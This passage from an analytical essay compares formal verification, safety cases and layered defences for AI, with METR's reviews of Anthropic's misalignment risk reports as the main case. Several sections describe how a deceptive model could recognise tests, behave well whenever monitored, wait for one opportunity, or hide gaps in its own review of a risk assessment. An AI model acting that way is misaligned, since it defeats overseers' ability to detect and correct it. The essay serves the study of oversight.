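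Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, also gave a political reason. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59 million in funding and supports eight projects in that field, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. In August 2026 ARIA folded Mathematics for Safe AI into another area, called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Dalrymple's original document now carries a note that the remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding.

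The programme originally sought to guarantee limits on what an AI could do in the world, using a gatekeeper. It survived, but its new tools mainly certify the code and control systems that an AI produces, which is useful whether or not the AI is aligned. Ammann still lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI they do not fully trust.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

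In his exchange with Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who correctly expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that by July 2026 AI models had settled two well-known open problems in mathematics, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

Proof had long been the laborious part of building verified software. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, put verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter, and they held up under sustained attack from testers. One of the components was seL4, the core of an operating system. But Ammann notes that the effort of proof has risen steeply with the size of the system, and she expects AI to change this.

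Suppose engineers need one year to write a specification and twenty to prove that their program meets it. If AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.2 years instead of 21, and five sixths of that time goes into the specification. Many more projects become worth attempting, but the chance that the specification leaves out something important stays the same. In Ammann's words, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so she wants people to examine those most carefully.

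Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They set aside requirements such as not driving humanity extinct and started with ones they considered easy, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials. A system could meet that requirement and still admit a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

Loopholes in a specification could become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. A human programmer who understands the specification and wants the system to work will usually avoid a loophole without noticing it. An AI that searches for any program with a valid proof may find one that exploits the loophole. People could use the same kind of search to find loopholes first, by asking an AI for a program that provably meets the specification but does something they would obviously reject. Each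 such program would be a counterexample to the specification, and a much more solid one than most failure stories, because a machine could check the proof. Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in roughly this way.

### How a safety case works

Nobody has a specification of harm precise enough for a verifier, but a developer can still write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a main claim, for example that the risk of catastrophe from a particular model is low. They split this into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keep splitting until they can support each claim with tests, records or expert judgement. They also list their assumptions so that reviewers know where to look for weaknesses.

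The developer who writes a safety case is much like the builder in the ELK game, and an outside reviewer is much like the breaker, though the rules differ.

| | Builder–breaker game | Safety case with outside review |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder defends | A training method | A particular system in a stated use |
| What the builder has to show | No plausible failure | Low enough risk |
| What the breaker can examine | The whole proposal | Whatever the developer discloses |
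| Result of a successful attack | The builder repairs or drops the method | The developer or a regulator decides |

A safety case is more practical than the builder–breaker game because it has to establish less. In a safety case, a company can argue that its current model is too weak to do much damage. That argument would fail in the game, where a training method has to work at any scale.

The third row matters because the developer also chooses the evidence. Selectively chosen arguments can mislead human reviewers even if each argument is valid, just as they could mislead ARC's heuristic estimator. The theorems about debate don't cover a safety case whose conclusion is highly sensitive to small errors in its parts.

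### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The argument has eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. The second is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. The third is that severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. The fourth is that unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts should also do little harm. Two more concern how far safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one of these judgements were wrong. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough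 kinds of threat, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the claim about unknown, general misalignment with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says at most that any one of these makes such misalignment "unlikely", and for two of them it says only "somewhat unlikely". It reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four, so a reviewer has to ask whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

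Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of such misalignment are even before any evidence is considered, and that each of the four kinds of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the model is sound. If the four are independent, the odds become 256 to 1 against misalignment, a chance of about 0.4%. If three of them rely on tests that a deceptive model could recognise, and so together count as only one, the odds are 16 to 1 and the chance is about 6%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

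In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

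Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic's argument did not rule out a misaligned model, which would have been a win for the breaker in the builder–breaker game. Anthropic's conclusion still stood under the looser standard of a safety case, but the grounds for accepting it will not last. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

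METR had given Anthropic's risk reports mixed reviews before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) described a failure that Anthropic's evaluations could have missed, but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but not the argument, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

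One could read this record as evidence that outside review works, since METR kept finding weaknesses that a company might prefer to overlook. But the company also reached conclusions that its published reasons did not support, and METR agreed with those conclusions partly for other reasons.

The reviewers' access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of their text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether any findings depended on the removed information.

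### Several imperfect defences

Some developers doubt that any single argument or safeguard will ever be good enough. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that it would use several safeguards together, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed, and would learn from releasing its models in stages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) takes a similar approach to measurement, combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to bring out bad behaviour. It also explains the limits of each. For example, a model may recognise a fixed test or behave differently in real use.

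Learning from use has an advantage over argument because it can reveal faults that nobody imagined. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in ten million. A test of 100,000 conversations would miss it 99% of the time, but in a model that holds 100 million conversations a day, it would appear about ten times on the first day. This helps only if somebody recognises the fault and the first ten cases do no permanent damage. Neither condition would hold for a deceptive model that waits for one good opportunity.

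Yudkowsky prefers one defence that should hold, because weak defences often fail together. OpenAI's methods could fail together if a model recognises the fixed tests, behaves well whenever it is monitored and suspects that it is talking to an auditor. But nobody has a defence as strong as Yudkowsky wants for a trained network. A developer who insisted on one could not release anything, a consequence that Yudkowsky would accept but OpenAI evidently does not.

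The two standards partly overlap, since part of Anthropic's case covers how safeguards would limit the harm if its other claims failed. But a developer cannot decide when to hold a model back by layering safeguards alone, because it can always add another layer to lower the risk a little instead of stopping. A safety case can settle the question, provided that someone sets the acceptable level of risk beforehand and has the power to enforce it.

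### What surviving an attack is worth

When critics fail to break an argument, the strength of that evidence depends on how good their search was. Cryptographers were reminded of this in July 2026 by a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Leo Ducas as a member of the international team behind HAWK. The method was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

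Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about organising the work. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from centuries to less than five minutes. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. The weakness endangered no one because nobody had deployed HAWK, and the review is meant to find such flaws before deployment.

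HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether one existed for HAWK. This partly supports Christiano's guess about SSH, that experts usually know where a security argument has a gap. But knowing about the gap did not lead the reviewers to the attack. The AI nearly missed it too. Several copies of the model were working together, and the first to consider the idea dismissed it as infeasible before a second made it work.

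This example from cryptography suggests caution about a safety case that has survived one lightweight review. Specialists studied a precisely defined scheme for two years without breaking it, and then a new kind of attacker broke it in less than three days of work. The example is an analogy and is not evidence that any particular alignment method is unsound.

Cryptographers also have an advantage over reviewers of safety cases, because they can often run an attack and see whether it recovers the key. When they can't, checking is slow even for them. Mythos Preview also improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack takes far too much computation to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

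Reviewers who use AI to attack safety cases will probably face a similar problem, with objections arriving much faster than people can judge them. Most would be failure stories, which nobody can run and which lack even the mathematics that let the researchers check the AES attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Claude may well notice gaps that people miss, but if it had the hidden aims the assessment is supposed to rule out, it would have a reason not to report those gaps.
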